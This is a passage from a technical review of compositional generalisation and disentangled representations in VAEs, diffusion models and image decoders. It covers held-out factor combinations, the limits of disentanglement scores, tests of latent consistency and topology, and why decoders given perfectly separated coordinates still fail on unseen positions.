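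Two further experiments tested the encoder without the usual decoder training. In one, the researchers trained an encoder to output the true factor values, without a decoder. In the other, they trained a full model on every combination, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder without the excluded combinations. The frozen decoder could already generate the missing images, so any failure had to come from the encoder. In both experiments the encoder misplaced the excluded combinations. The decoder may also contribute to failures in ordinary training, since a decoder can fail even when it receives the correct factor values.

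### Factors that share pixels

One earlier success seemed to contradict these results. Nicholas Watters and others had shown that a VAE with a spatial broadcast decoder, which copies the code to every location in the image and adds the location's coordinates, could place unseen combinations correctly in its code. Their dataset contained only circles at different positions, and they left the middle of the image empty during training. Montero and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result. They then let the object be a triangle or a square, and left out only one of these shapes in the middle. The model failed, although it had seen the other shape there.

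Montero and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to handle unseen combinations depends on how the factors combine in the image. In Shapes3D, floor hue and wall hue determine different pixels, so a model can learn each from its own region without learning how they combine. In an image of a white shape on a black background, the colour of a given pixel depends on both shape and position, and a small change in either can switch it from black to white. Montero and colleagues call such factors interactive.

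To test this, they left out combinations of factors that do not interact. In Shapes3D they left out certain floor hues with certain wall hues, and in MPI3D certain shapes with one background colour. This time the same kind of model placed the new combinations correctly in its latent space and reconstructed them. Two more specialised models, one with separate discrete latents for factors such as shape and the other with a code built around transformations, failed on factors that do interact.

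This distinction also helps to explain why Schott and colleagues' models combined hues in Shapes3D but not the two joint angles in MPI3D. It isn't a complete account, because a circle's column and row also jointly determine the same pixels, yet the model with the spatial broadcast decoder handled them correctly. This is probably because moving an object across the image changes the pixels in the same way everywhere, and convolutional networks apply the same operation at every location. Factors that interact may therefore be hard to combine, and they test whether the network's architecture already fits the way they combine.

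### Recognising new combinations

Mahon and colleagues argue that reconstructions are a poor way to judge a representation because pixel errors depend heavily on the decoder, so they tested recognition instead. They picked a shape and a size, removed every image that had both, and trained a model on the rest. Then they trained a classifier to predict shape and size from the codes of the training images, and applied it to the codes of the removed images.

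The table gives the average accuracy for β-VAE codes, adjusted so that guessing scores 0%. The comparison uses the same method with a random test set.

| Dataset | Factor | Number of values | New combinations | Random test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 3 | 0% | 82% |
| dSprites | Size | 6 | 62% | 66% |
| Shapes3D | Shape | 4 | 33% | 96% |
| Shapes3D | Size | 8 | 68% | 97% |
| MPI3D | Shape | 6 | 89% | 91% |
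| MPI3D | Size | 2 | 4% | 77% |

On dSprites the classifier recognised the size of a new combination almost as well as on a random test set, but never its shape. MPI3D shows the opposite pattern, so shape is not always the harder factor. In all three datasets, accuracy fell more for the factor with fewer values, which a shortcut could explain. If the excluded combination is a large cube, every cube in the MPI3D training set is small, so a classifier can learn to answer "small" whenever it detects a cube. The reverse shortcut is weaker, because knowing that an object is large rules out only one of six shapes.

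This explanation is tentative, since Mahon and colleagues tested only five to eight combinations per dataset. They also doubt that the classifier caused the failures, because a linear classifier, which cannot easily learn such rules, did even worse. The encoder could have learned the same association. Even a fully supervised method that assigns a group of latents to each factor scored almost 0% on new combinations in dSprites and Shapes3D, despite nearly perfect accuracy on random test images.

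### Do disentanglement scores predict generalisation?

Mahon and colleagues found that better-scoring models recognised new combinations more often, but Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, found no such benefit. Xu and colleagues trained β-VAE and β-TCVAE on 10% of the images in dSprites or MPI3D. They then froze the models, used a few hundred labelled images, typically 500, to fit linear models that predicted the factors, and tested the linear models on the other 90%.

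Raising β made the predictions worse, and setting it to 0, which removes the penalty, usually gave the best results. Layers just before or after the latents often gave better predictions than the latents themselves.

| Study | Measure of generalisation | Relation to disentanglement scores |
|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | Predicting factors in held-out images | Correlation of 0.63 with DCI-D |
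| Montero and colleagues, 2021 | Reconstructing excluded combinations | None found |
| Xu and colleagues | Linear prediction from few labels | None or negative on dSprites |
| Mahon and colleagues | Classifying excluded combinations of shape and size | Correlations of 0.46 with DCI-D, 0.57 with MIG and 0.85 with SNC |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues chose a small set of training images at random. Each combination of factor values occurs only once in these datasets, so every test image was a new combination, but no pair of values was systematically missing from training. Their test therefore measures how efficiently a code uses data more than whether it can combine factors in a new way.

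Their main comparison also changed two things at once, because a higher β both encourages independent latents and removes information about the image. The poor results at high β are therefore good evidence against a heavy penalty but weaker evidence against disentanglement itself.

The correlations that Mahon and colleagues report have a different weakness, because pooling the datasets lets differences in difficulty contribute. A dataset that is easy to disentangle may also be easy to generalise on. The researchers considered separate correlations uninformative on dSprites and MPI3D because performance was too close to guessing. On Shapes3D alone, the correlation was 0.85 for the single-neuron classification score (SNC), 0.80 for MIG and 0.47 for DCI-D. SNC may predict this task well partly because it is also a classification test.

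A disentanglement score may help to choose between similar models on similar data. It cannot replace a test on combinations left out of training, because models with nearly perfect scores have failed such tests.

### Where separation has helped

Several studies report successes that the negative results do not rule out, and their designs differ in important ways. Montero and colleagues discuss a VAE that reconstructed handwritten digits with combinations left out of training, such as a thick 7. That study did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so a mixed code might have done equally well. Another model drew a room with a combination of floor, wall and object colours absent from its training set, but it is unclear how many similar rooms the set contained.

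*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) studied codes that two networks develop to communicate. When each position in a message referred to one attribute of the input, the language was very likely to generalise. The networks received lists of attributes, though, so they did not have to extract them from pixels. Xu and colleagues note that the languages could also generalise without this structure if the training inputs were varied enough.

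Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to images. Their encoder turned each image into a message, a sequence of discrete symbols, and the decoder reconstructed the image from it. With 100 or 500 labels on dSprites, features computed from these messages predicted the factors better than features from any VAE they compared. Allowing messages of different lengths and choosing symbols partly at random both helped. These results are evidence for a different kind of code rather than for separate latents, because the standard score for structure in such messages did not strongly predict how well they generalised.

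In robotics, *GDLAM* (2026) divides a code for a robot's actions into four groups of latents and compares it with models that use an undivided code. The grouped model had the lowest error on familiar data and the smallest increase in error on four sets of tasks from another benchmark. This supports grouping latents, but the new tasks differed from the training data in many ways at once, so the result does not show how well the model combines familiar values in new ways.

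### A graded test of composition

The largest newer test shows that the difficulty of composition depends strongly on how much the training set leaves out. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 supervised models on six datasets. They graded each test by a number c, which is roughly how many factor values the least familiar test images share with their closest training image.

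If the factors are shape, size and hue, a training set with c = 2 might lack small blue cubes but contain small cubes in other hues, blue cubes in other sizes and small blue objects of other shapes. With c = 1, it also lacks those three pairs of values. With c = 0, the test includes values that never occurred in training. With c = 3, it is an ordinary test on combinations seen in training.

This grading shows how a network can pass a composition test without separating the factors. Suppose a network stores shape and size together, so that "small cube" is a single item. It can still recognise a small blue cube when c = 2, because it has seen small cubes in other colours, but not when c = 1, because it has never seen a small cube. Schott and colleagues' composition split is of the easier kind, since most test images match some training image in every factor but one. *What Drives Compositional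 Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) uses a similar grading for image generators, with test combinations that differ from training in one or two factors.

No model generalised at c = 0, and almost all were perfect on familiar combinations. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were also close to perfect at c = 2 or above but struggled at c = 1. These results, from newer architectures and a stricter test, confirm the earlier finding that standard networks fail on the harder combinations. On the photographs of MPI3D, the networks did much better than those of Schott and colleagues, but the two studies are hard to compare there because the newer one treats every factor as a set of classes. This also avoids the problem of numbered colours.

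The same study contains some of the best evidence that separation can help. A model with a separate network for each factor beat the strongest ordinary architecture by about 21 percentage points on average. Separating only the first layer achieved much of that gain. On MPI3D at c = 1, an ordinary ResNet-18 identified all the factors correctly in 42% of test images, compared with 54% when each factor had its own first layer and 71% when each had its own network. Separate first layers increased the number of parameters by at most 16%, while separate networks increased it by 300% to 600%.

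Unlike the disentangled VAEs, these networks separate the computation that leads from pixels to each factor, as well as the final code. When the shape network trains, errors in predicting size do not change its weights. It can still learn that certain sizes never occur with certain shapes, which may be why even fully separated networks got 29% of the MPI3D images wrong. The method also requires labels for every factor.

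### Combining factors that are already separate

Someone who already has a reliable code could instead change the network that combines the factors. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, return to the two-image task but replace the images with given factor values. They represent an object as

**O** = Σⱼ **r**ⱼ ⊗ **f**ⱼ,

where **r**ⱼ is a vector for a property such as colour, **f**ⱼ is a vector for its value, and ⊗ multiplies every element of one by every element of the other. The property vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying **O** by the vector for colour returns the value for colour and cancels everything else. A network can therefore look up a property in the same way whatever the object's other properties are.

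In tests with held-out combinations such as red squares, one layer built on this principle had a lower error than one layer of ordinary attention or a small residual network. The advantage remained when the researchers made factors interact by adding an extra component to the code, such as the sum of size and position. These interactions are much simpler than the way shape and position interact in an image. The result suggests that an explicit rule for combining factors can help once the factors are known, but the encoder's failures remain unsolved.

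*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examines what must be true of the code if a classifier generalises to new combinations. According to its title, different factors must lie along perpendicular directions. Such a code is factorised but does not need one latent per factor. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a code can meet it on every training image and still misplace the images left out of training.

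### Choosing what to leave out

A useful test leaves a whole range of combinations of two factors out of training, where both factors determine the same pixels, as shape and position do. A control leaves out combinations of two factors that affect separate regions, such as floor hue and wall hue. If a model fails the control too, the problem may be undertraining.

Evaluators should compute the disentanglement score separately for training images and held-out images. A large gap reveals the kind of encoder failure that Montero and colleagues found. It also helps to fit a second readout on some of the held-out images and test it on the rest. If this readout succeeds where the original failed, the code still contains the information but stores it in a different place.

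Separate results for each factor matter even more here than in ordinary scoring, because most factors in a test image may have values seen in training. Two simple baselines help readers interpret the results. One copies the factors of the nearest training image, and the other replaces every unseen value with the nearest one seen in training. If a model scores no higher than these baselines, its score is no evidence that it learned how the factor works beyond the training set.

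## Testing whether one factor is represented consistently over its whole range

A model that combines familiar factor values correctly can still fail on a new value of one factor. For example, to place a spot in a column absent from the training data, the model needs a code that changes in the same way with every sideways step. Most disentanglement scores do not measure this consistency.

Suppose we shuffle the 32 values of x in the code (x, y) for the spot images before storing them in their latent, so that columns 1, 2 and 3 might become 19, 4 and 27. The latent still identifies the column exactly and carries 5 bits about x and none about y, so MIG stays at 1. The FactorVAE score does not change either, because the latent still stays constant whenever the column does. A decision tree with enough splits can isolate each of the 32 values, so a tree-based DCI-D can also stay near 1.

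By contrast, the R² of a linear fit for x falls from 1 for the ordered code to an average of 1/31, or about 0.03, over all possible shuffles. This drop appears only if the scoring program treats columns as numbers, which Locatello and colleagues' version of SAP does not.

Even R² can be high despite a local fault. Suppose a code stores every column correctly except columns 13 to 19, which it stores in reverse order, so that 13 changes places with 19, 14 with 18, and 15 with 17. Its R² is 0.96. Yet if a user raised the latent steadily, the spot would jump from column 12 to 19, move back to 13 and then jump to 20.

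Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, proposed a score that directly measures consistency for factors that wrap round, such as angles. They subtract from each image's code the average code over all angles, with the other factors held fixed, and use principal component analysis to reduce the result to two dimensions. They then turn each point back by a whole-number multiple of its known angle and measure how widely the points scatter. If equal steps in the factor always turn the code by the same amount, all the points land in one place and the score is 0. If the codes lie on a circle of radius 1 but in shuffled order, the points stay scattered and the score is close to 1. Most of the common VAE methods they tested did not learn consistent codes in this sense.

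### Spots on a wrapped canvas

Liang and colleagues examined consistency in diffusion models that draw a spot at requested coordinates. They first needed to distinguish a factorised code from a joint one. This is hard with ordinary spot images because separate lines for x and y together span a flat sheet, and a joint code for position can also be a flat sheet. They therefore wrapped the canvas, joining its left edge to its right and its top to its bottom, so that each coordinate runs round a circle and the positions together form a torus.

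A factorised code gives each circle its own plane:

(cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b), where a = 2πx/32 and b = 2πy/32.

This shape, called a Clifford torus, needs four dimensions, and a step in x has the same effect whatever y is. A joint code can save a dimension by using the surface of a doughnut:

((2 + cos b) cos a, (2 + cos b) sin a, sin b).

Here the circle for x has radius 3 at one value of y and radius 1 at another, so the same step in x can move the code three times as far at the first value of y as at the second.

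Liang and colleagues used persistent homology to confirm that the model's activations formed a torus. This method links nearby points at a range of distances and counts the features that persist. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues, who trained networks to remember the orientations of two lines, point out in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) that these counts are the same for both kinds of torus. They developed two geometric tests to tell the shapes apart.

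Both tests use rings. Holding the row fixed while the column runs round the canvas traces one ring in the code, and the ring's first two principal components define a plane. The orthogonality test measures the angles between the components of different rings. The parallelism test takes a component **h** of one ring and measures how much of it lies outside the plane of another:

r = ‖**h** − PPᵀ**h**‖²,

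where the columns of P are the other ring's two components. The residual r is 0 if **h** lies in that plane and 1 if it is perpendicular to it. On a Clifford torus, rings for x and rings for y lie in perpendicular planes, while rings for x at different rows lie in parallel planes. The memory networks of Cueva and colleagues closely matched this pattern.

The diffusion model only partly matched the Clifford torus. Its rings for x and y were mostly perpendicular, but so were its rings for the same coordinate. Its effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ² for principal components with variances λ, was also higher than the 4 expected for an evenly covered Clifford torus. Liang and colleagues found that it rose early in training, then fell and settled at about 7. They concluded that the model was "hyper-factorised", meaning that it represented x separately from y but also represented different values of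 x in almost perpendicular directions, like categories that overlap only with their neighbours.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the test, which compares how the code varies with x in different rows. If the code added a category for x to a separate code for y, it would vary with x in the same way in every row, and the planes would be parallel. Nearly perpendicular planes mean that the code for x changes with y, so the two coordinates are not completely separate.

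The raw images would give much the same result. Spots in rows 5 and 20 share almost no pixels, so their rings lie in nearly perpendicular planes, and the plane for any row is at least 73 degrees from the plane for any column. But the effective dimension of the raw images is about 80, so the network organised the positions far more compactly than the pixels do, while keeping some of the pixels' local character.

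### Leaving out a strip of positions

The images a model draws give more direct evidence than its activations. Liang and colleagues used an unwrapped canvas and replaced each spot with a cross, the sum of a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y. They left out every cross with either coordinate between 13 and 19, then had the model draw them. They counted a coordinate as correct if it was less than one pixel off.

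When only x was in the missing range, the model usually placed y correctly and x incorrectly. The reverse happened when only y was in the missing range. When both were, the model usually got both wrong. It could therefore use a familiar value of one coordinate alongside an unseen value of the other, but it could not fill in the missing values.

They also trained models on single stripes, which covered every position from 0 to 32.

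| Training images | Result for crosses in the missing strips |
|---|---|
| Crosses only | Familiar coordinate correct, unseen coordinate wrong |
| Single stripes only | Often one stripe in the right place, with the other missing |
| Crosses and single stripes | Both coordinates correct |

The last result is evidence of composition but not of interpolation, because the stripes supplied the values that the crosses lacked. Training on stripes alone covered every value but included no example of two stripes crossing. Very few such examples were enough, and when the researchers added images that showed only part of a crossing at the edge of the canvas, the model did at least as well as the one trained on ordinary crosses and stripes.

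Spots were harder because a spot is the product of two stripes, not their sum. Training on stripes and on spots outside the strips gave an accuracy of up to 70% inside the strips, and keeping only 20% of those training spots made little difference. In another test, the researchers removed a square of spot positions but kept every row and column in training. As the square grew, accuracy fell slowly when the square was in the centre and quickly when it was in a corner. If the model had fully learned to combine the coordinates, its accuracy would not depend on the square's location in this way, so nearby training spots probably helped in the centre.

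Narrow gaps are also an easy test because the images inside them closely resemble neighbouring training images. Liang and colleagues widened a single vertical strip and found that accuracy inside it declined gradually, while the code broke into increasingly separate pieces. As the gap grew from 1 pixel to 3.5 and then 8, the squared difference between the image in its middle and the nearest training image rose from 3% to 32% and then 86% of its maximum.

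The geometric tests and the strip experiment only weakly support each other because they used different models and images. The researchers expect the wrapped and unwrapped models to encode position similarly, but they ran the ring tests only on the wrapped model.

### An earlier result on coupled learning

An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Fiete and Liu, 2024), had suggested that diffusion models might not separate x from y at all. Liang, Fiete and Liu spaced the training positions 0.1 pixels apart in x but one pixel apart in y. They expected the model to learn x sooner, because finer spacing had sped up learning in their other experiments. Instead, the R² values for the two coordinates moved together during training, and the model generally placed y more accurately than x.

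A model can learn two coordinates at the same rate without encoding them jointly. The coordinates share most of the network's weights, so getting better at drawing spots could improve both even if the model encoded them separately. The R² values are also weak evidence about geometry, because the researchers computed them after compressing the activations to three dimensions with UMAP, a visualisation method that does not preserve distances or angles. The later ring tests are better evidence that the model mostly separates the coordinates, although they also do not rule out some coupling.

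The workshop paper also reported good results when training left out a central square covering 3.5% or 10% of the positions. This is consistent with the failure on strips, because filling in the square tests composition, whereas filling in a strip tests interpolation.

### How a continuous code might form

In the workshop experiments, the code for position developed in three phases. At first it had no clear structure, and the model drew no spot, several spots or one in the wrong place. The code then formed a roughly two-dimensional sheet with the positions out of order, and the model usually drew a single misplaced spot. Finally, the sheet became ordered and the spots appeared in the right places.

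Liang and colleagues later linked this process to percolation theory, which studies when scattered local connections join into one large network. They treated two training images as connected if their spots overlapped. With few images, the data form small, separate clusters, and the pixels contain no information about how the clusters are arranged. Above a critical number of images, most belong to one cluster, and chains of overlapping spots link distant positions.

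On a large square grid, if each spot overlaps only its four nearest neighbours, a giant cluster appears once the training set contains about 59% of the positions. If spots also overlap their diagonal neighbours, about 41% is enough. Wider spots should therefore allow a model to learn from fewer images.

To test this, the researchers trained models on increasing fractions of 1,024 positions, keeping the positions the same for every spot width and the total amount of training constant. As predicted, models generally needed fewer positions to learn when the spots were wider. But accuracy varied a great deal for narrow spots, and the change was gradual, whereas percolation on a large grid would produce a sharp change.

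One result contradicts the simplest version of the percolation theory. Spots with σ = 0.1 occupy a single pixel and never overlap, yet models learned to place them when training included 80% or 90% of the positions. The researchers suggest that noise added during training blurs the spots, making them effectively wider. The network also receives the coordinates as numerical encodings, from which it could learn which positions are neighbours even when the images do not overlap. The researchers also chose the overlap threshold in their simulation to match the experiments. Percolation is therefore a plausible explanation of why overlap helps, but these experiments do not establish that it determines when a continuous code forms.

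### Factors that are not straight lines

A single latent that gives a different code to each value of a circular factor, such as an angle, a hue or position on a wrapped canvas, has to jump somewhere. Let c(θ) be the latent's value at angle θ, and let D(θ) = c(θ) − c(θ + 180°). Adding 180° to θ reverses the sign of D, so if c is continuous, D must be 0 at some angle, and that angle and its opposite have the same code.

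Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, found the expected effect in a β-VAE trained on objects that varied in hue and size. Changing the latent most closely related to hue always took the colour from green-cyan to red-magenta, but it passed through either yellow and orange or blue and purple, depending on the starting image. A second latent also carried information about hue. The model scored about 0.96 on InfoM, a measure of modularity, at one typical setting, so the score did not reveal that each latent covered only part of the hue circle.

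The researchers count this as a failure, and it is one for a user who wants a single slider for hue. However, the two latents together may still encode hue well as a circle. A linear regression that predicts hue as a number from 0 to 1 cannot score well on such a code, because the number jumps where the circle closes. Even a perfect circle gives an R² of only 0.61 for hue. Averaging this with a perfect 1 for size gives 0.80, close to the β-VAE's score of 0.79. When the researchers treated the factors as classes, the score rose to 0.95. Moving both latents together round a circle would be a fairer test than moving them one at a time.

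A model with a circular latent space can still fail to represent rotation as an unbroken circle. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trained encoders to place each image of a rotated object on a circle. The objects were a simple block shape, a teapot and an aeroplane, each tested with 15 random seeds. An ordinary VAE learned an unbroken circle 0 times for the block, 6 for the teapot and 0 for the aeroplane. Raising β to 4 changed these counts to 2, 15 and 5. Letting the encoder assign several possible angles to an image early in training, also with β = 4, gave 9, 13 and 7.

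The encoder first places the images on a closed path in a plane, then projects the path onto the circle from the centre. The most common fault began with a path shaped like a figure of eight. If the path crosses itself near the centre, the projection breaks it into two separate arcs. To join them correctly, one arc would have to pass through the other, which would temporarily give different images the same code and make reconstruction worse. Small training steps therefore tend to leave the break in place.

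Two of their measurements are useful for other models. The winding number counts how many times the code goes round its circle as the object turns once, and should be 1 or −1. *Topological degree as a discrete diagnostic for disentanglement* (2024) applies the same idea to other closed spaces, such as spheres. A correct winding number doesn't guarantee an unbroken code. All 15 ordinary VAEs had a correct number on the teapots, but only 6 had unbroken codes. The continuity score divides the largest step in the code by the 90th-percentile step, after adjusting for the size of each step in the factor. Esmaeili and colleagues accept values below 10. The score detects an isolated jump but can miss complete disorder. A shuffled code usually scores below 2 because nearly all its steps are large.

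Symmetry can also prevent an encoder from representing orientation consistently. If an equilateral triangle has a tiny mark at one corner, turning it by 120 degrees barely changes the image, but an encoder that stores orientation separately must move its code by a third of a circle. In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) prove that no continuous encoder can store such a transformation in its own subspace for every possible image. A dataset without nearly symmetric images can avoid the problem, so orientation tests should cover each shape separately. Bouchacourt et al. instead let a rotation change the whole code in a predictable way, which keeps the encoder continuous but means that orientation and shape no longer have separate parts of the code.

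### Uneven factors and FactoMap

Some factors affect the image more strongly at some values than at others. Changing an object's hue changes every pixel it covers. The number of these pixels grows as the square of the object's width s, so the Euclidean distance between the images before and after the change grows as s. Changing the object's size mainly affects a thin band along its edge, so that distance grows as √s. Doubling the size therefore makes hue about 1.4 times as influential relative to size. Gupta and colleagues found that rendered images closely matched this prediction, and proved that rescaling hue and size separately cannot make their effects uniform.

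This limits methods that assume the rendering process nearly preserves distances, including the autoencoder recipe of Nelson and colleagues. It also means that consistency has to be defined relative to either the factor or the image. A code is consistent in the factor if every hue step is a rotation around a circle of fixed radius, but if the radius grows with the object's size, the code instead follows how much the image changes. At size zero the object has no visible hue, so that circle shrinks to a point.

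The method that Gupta and colleagues propose, FactoMap, builds the expected shape into the code. The user supplies a lattice of sites, and each site stores a prototype image. The lattice can be a flat grid, a cylinder whose hue axis wraps round, or a cone-like surface whose hue circles grow with size. Training works as follows:

1. Find the site k whose prototype is closest to the current image.
2. Move that prototype towards the image.
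3. Move the other prototypes towards it too, with weight exp(−d²/2σ²) for a site at lattice distance d from k.
4. Reduce σ during training, so that distant sites gradually stop affecting one another.

Nearby sites come to store similar images, and the code for a new image is the position of the site whose stored image is closest to it. The two ends of the hue scale are almost the same colour. When only hue varied, an open line of 40 sites placed these ends 39 sites apart, while a ring placed them next to each other.

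When both factors varied, the cone-like lattice separated hue and size better than the cylinder or the grid. Its hue coordinate removed 89% of the uncertainty about hue, compared with 67% for the best single latent of the β-VAE. The lattice did worse than the β-VAE on size, removing 78% of the uncertainty compared with 87%.

FactoMap is most useful when the user already knows how the factors behave, because the user has to choose the lattice. The study covers only two factors. The 800 prototypes are discrete sites, so the code does not represent every intermediate value. For those who prefer an autoencoder, *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) describes how to give a VAE a chosen latent shape, such as a Möbius strip.

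### A procedure for testing one factor

The first step is to sweep one factor in fine, irregular steps while holding the others fixed. For an encoder, the experimenter records the code of every image. For a generator, the experimenter records the activations at the same layer and noise level each time and also measures the factor in the finished image, for example by comparing a spot's actual position with the requested one.

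Dividing the distance between neighbouring codes by the size of the step in the factor gives the code's rate of change, and a sharp peak in that rate suggests a break. Sampling the same stretch at half the spacing tests whether the break is real. If the code is continuous, its steps also shrink by about half, but a jump stays the same size however fine the sampling. This test also exposes shuffled codes, which the continuity score can miss.

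The direction of each step and the distance over longer stretches help identify the kind of code. The table gives the results of a sweep over 32 columns for five codes. Its last column is the average distance between codes eight columns apart, divided by the average distance between neighbouring codes.

| Code for x | Step sizes | Turn from one step to the next | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
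| x | equal | none | 8 |
| x³ | from 7 to 2,977 | none | 7.4 |
| Circle, on a wrapped canvas | equal | 11.25° | 7.2 |
| Shuffled values | irregular | reverses about two-thirds of the time | about 1 |
| A separate latent for each column | equal | 120° | 1 |

The last code has equal steps but represents the columns as unrelated categories, so step size alone is not enough to test consistency. If neighbouring categories overlap, the distance grows over the first few columns and then levels off.

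Repeating the sweep with different values of the other factors tests whether the code for x depends on them. If the same horizontal shift in the image changes the representation in different directions at different values of y, the code for x depends on y. Running the same test on two baselines, the raw pixels and an untrained network, shows how much of the pattern comes from the images or the architecture.

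Interpolation can be tested by training new models with a range of values missing. The range should be missing for one factor only, so that errors in the other factors can reveal whether the model still separates them. The gap should start narrower than the object and widen until the images in the middle hardly overlap with any training image. Each width needs several seeds, and the results can be shown by plotting the error in the middle of the gap against the pixel difference from the nearest training image. The direction of the errors also helps show how a model fails. A model that copies its nearest example will place the object at the edge of the gap, whereas the encoders that Schott and colleagues tested tended to err towards the training mean when a value lay beyond the training range.

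If retraining takes too much compute, an encoder already trained on the full range can be tested instead. The test fits a linear readout that predicts the factor from codes on both sides of a gap, then applies it to the codes inside. If the factor is an angle, the readout predicts its sine and cosine. Accurate predictions show that the code continues in a straight line across the gap or, for an angle, follows the same circle. A failure may only mean that the code is curved, as with x³, so the step sizes and directions should be used to tell a smooth distortion from a real break. Because the encoder has already trained on every value, this test measures only how orderly its code is, and any claim about unseen values still requires the gap experiments.

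## Why an image decoder given perfectly separated factors can still fail

When a generator draws a new combination of factors wrongly, the cause may be the code it received. In *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by removing the encoder. They gave decoders a spot's true x and y coordinates, each through its own inputs, and trained them to draw the spot, but the decoders still failed on new combinations of x and y. The study later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*.

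The images were 28 by 28 pixels, and the training set left out every image with a spot in a central square. The training set still included spots in every row and column, so the task tested whether the decoder could combine familiar rows and columns in new ways.

The researchers encoded the coordinates in four ways. For a spot at column 8, row 20, the scalar encoding is the numbers 8 and 20. The one-hot encoding uses 28 inputs for the column, with only the eighth active, and 28 for the row, with only the twentieth active. The local-bump encoding uses the same 56 inputs but also partly activates the neighbours of those two. The positional encoding is of a kind that typically describes a number by sines and cosines of several frequencies. Most experiments used a small convolutional decoder with about 315,000 parameters, and a fully connected decoder of similar size gave similar results.

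The decoders failed inside the withheld square with all four encodings. They often drew several spots instead of one, and these tended to line up with the requested column or row. Pokel and Grewe (2026), in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, reproduced the failure with their own convolutional and VAE-style decoders, whose errors were much larger inside the square than outside it.

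### A sum of remembered images

Liang, Qian and colleagues concluded that the decoder had memorised its training images. Asked for an unseen combination, it added together remembered images that shared the requested column or the requested row. They describe this with an "either matches" rule for the similarity between two positions:

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ,

where κₓ is 1 if the columns are equal and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ does the same for the rows. The last term prevents a position that matches in both from counting twice.

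Suppose the withheld square covers columns and rows 11 to 18, and we ask for a spot at (14, 15).

| Image | κₓ | κᵧ | K | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (22, 15) | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (22, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (14, 15) | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Of the 720 whole-pixel positions left for training, 20 share the column and 20 share the row. Dividing by the total gives each of these 40 images a weight of 1/40. If the spots are as narrow as in our earlier examples, the average of these images is a faint cross with a hole in the middle. The arms have about 9% of a spot's full brightness, but the pixel at (14, 15), which should be the brightest, has about 0.1%.

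The real decoders drew a few distinct spots rather than a uniform cross, so they must have weighted some memorised images much more than others. The rule predicts which images contribute, but not how much each one contributes.

Two tests support this diagnosis. In one, the researchers gave the decoder the requested column with the average of all the row inputs in training, then the requested row with the average column input. The sum of the two outputs closely resembled the decoder's image for the unseen pair. They showed this for the local-bump encoding, where an average row weakly activates many row inputs at once. The test would tell us little about the scalar encoding, because the average of many row numbers is another row number.

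The other test measured how much the decoder's images for unseen positions overlapped with its images for training positions. The pattern of overlaps resembled the "either matches" rule. A correct decoder would not produce this pattern, because a spot in the middle of the square shares hardly any bright pixels with a spot outside it.

The decoder therefore used the separation in its input and could respond to the column and the row independently. But it used each coordinate to retrieve whole spots from training, when it should have used each one to narrow down where a single spot could go.

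A theorem explains why a network might behave like this. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which apply a fixed transformation to the input and train only a linear readout. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, as it does for one-hot inputs. For an input with two components, such as a column and a row, the output on the training set can take the form

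f(x, y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₁₂(x, y).

The last term can memorise any training combination. For a combination absent from training, this term disappears and only f₁(x) + f₂(y) remains. The same holds for every pixel, so for a new combination the model can only add an image that depends on x to an image that depends on y, which is the form Liang, Qian and colleagues observed. A spot is a product of two stripes and cannot be written as such a sum.

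The theorem does not strictly cover these decoders, because they learn internal features and because neither scalar nor local-bump inputs meet its assumption about similarity. But Lippl and Stachenfeld found that it described convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers well on several tasks that can be solved with a sum. Even on those tasks, separate inputs were not always enough, because models sometimes kept part of what they had memorised after learning the right rule, or relied on accidental correlations in the training data.

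The same kind of superposition occurs with a single factor. Liang, Qian and colleagues trained a decoder to draw one handwritten "4" at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. They supplied the angle as its cosine and sine, so the input varied continuously. For angles inside the gap, the decoder drew a cross-fade of the digit at 160 and 200 degrees instead of rotating it.

### Does the decoder mix the factors again?

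The researchers' second explanation is that the layers of the decoder gradually "re-entangle" x and y. To measure this, they looked at how each layer responds to small changes in position. Let **a**(x, y) be a layer's activations, and let J be the matrix whose two columns are ∂**a**/∂x and ∂**a**/∂y. The metric tensor is the 2 by 2 matrix

g = JᵀJ.

Its entry g_xx is the squared length of the change that a small step in x causes, and g_yy is the same for y. The entry g_xy is the dot product of the two changes, which is 0 if they are perpendicular.

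The volume measure, √det(g), is the area that a small unit of canvas takes up in the layer's activations. For the code (3x, y) it is 3 everywhere. If it varies sharply between positions, the layer stretches some parts of the canvas and squeezes others. The factorisation score is

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|).

This score cannot fall below 0.5, because the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, √(g_xx g_yy), which is at most half of g_xx + g_yy. A score of 0.5 therefore means complete local confusion, where a step in x and a step in y change the activations in the same way. If the two changes have equal lengths and meet at 60 degrees, the score is 0.75, halfway between the minimum and the maximum.

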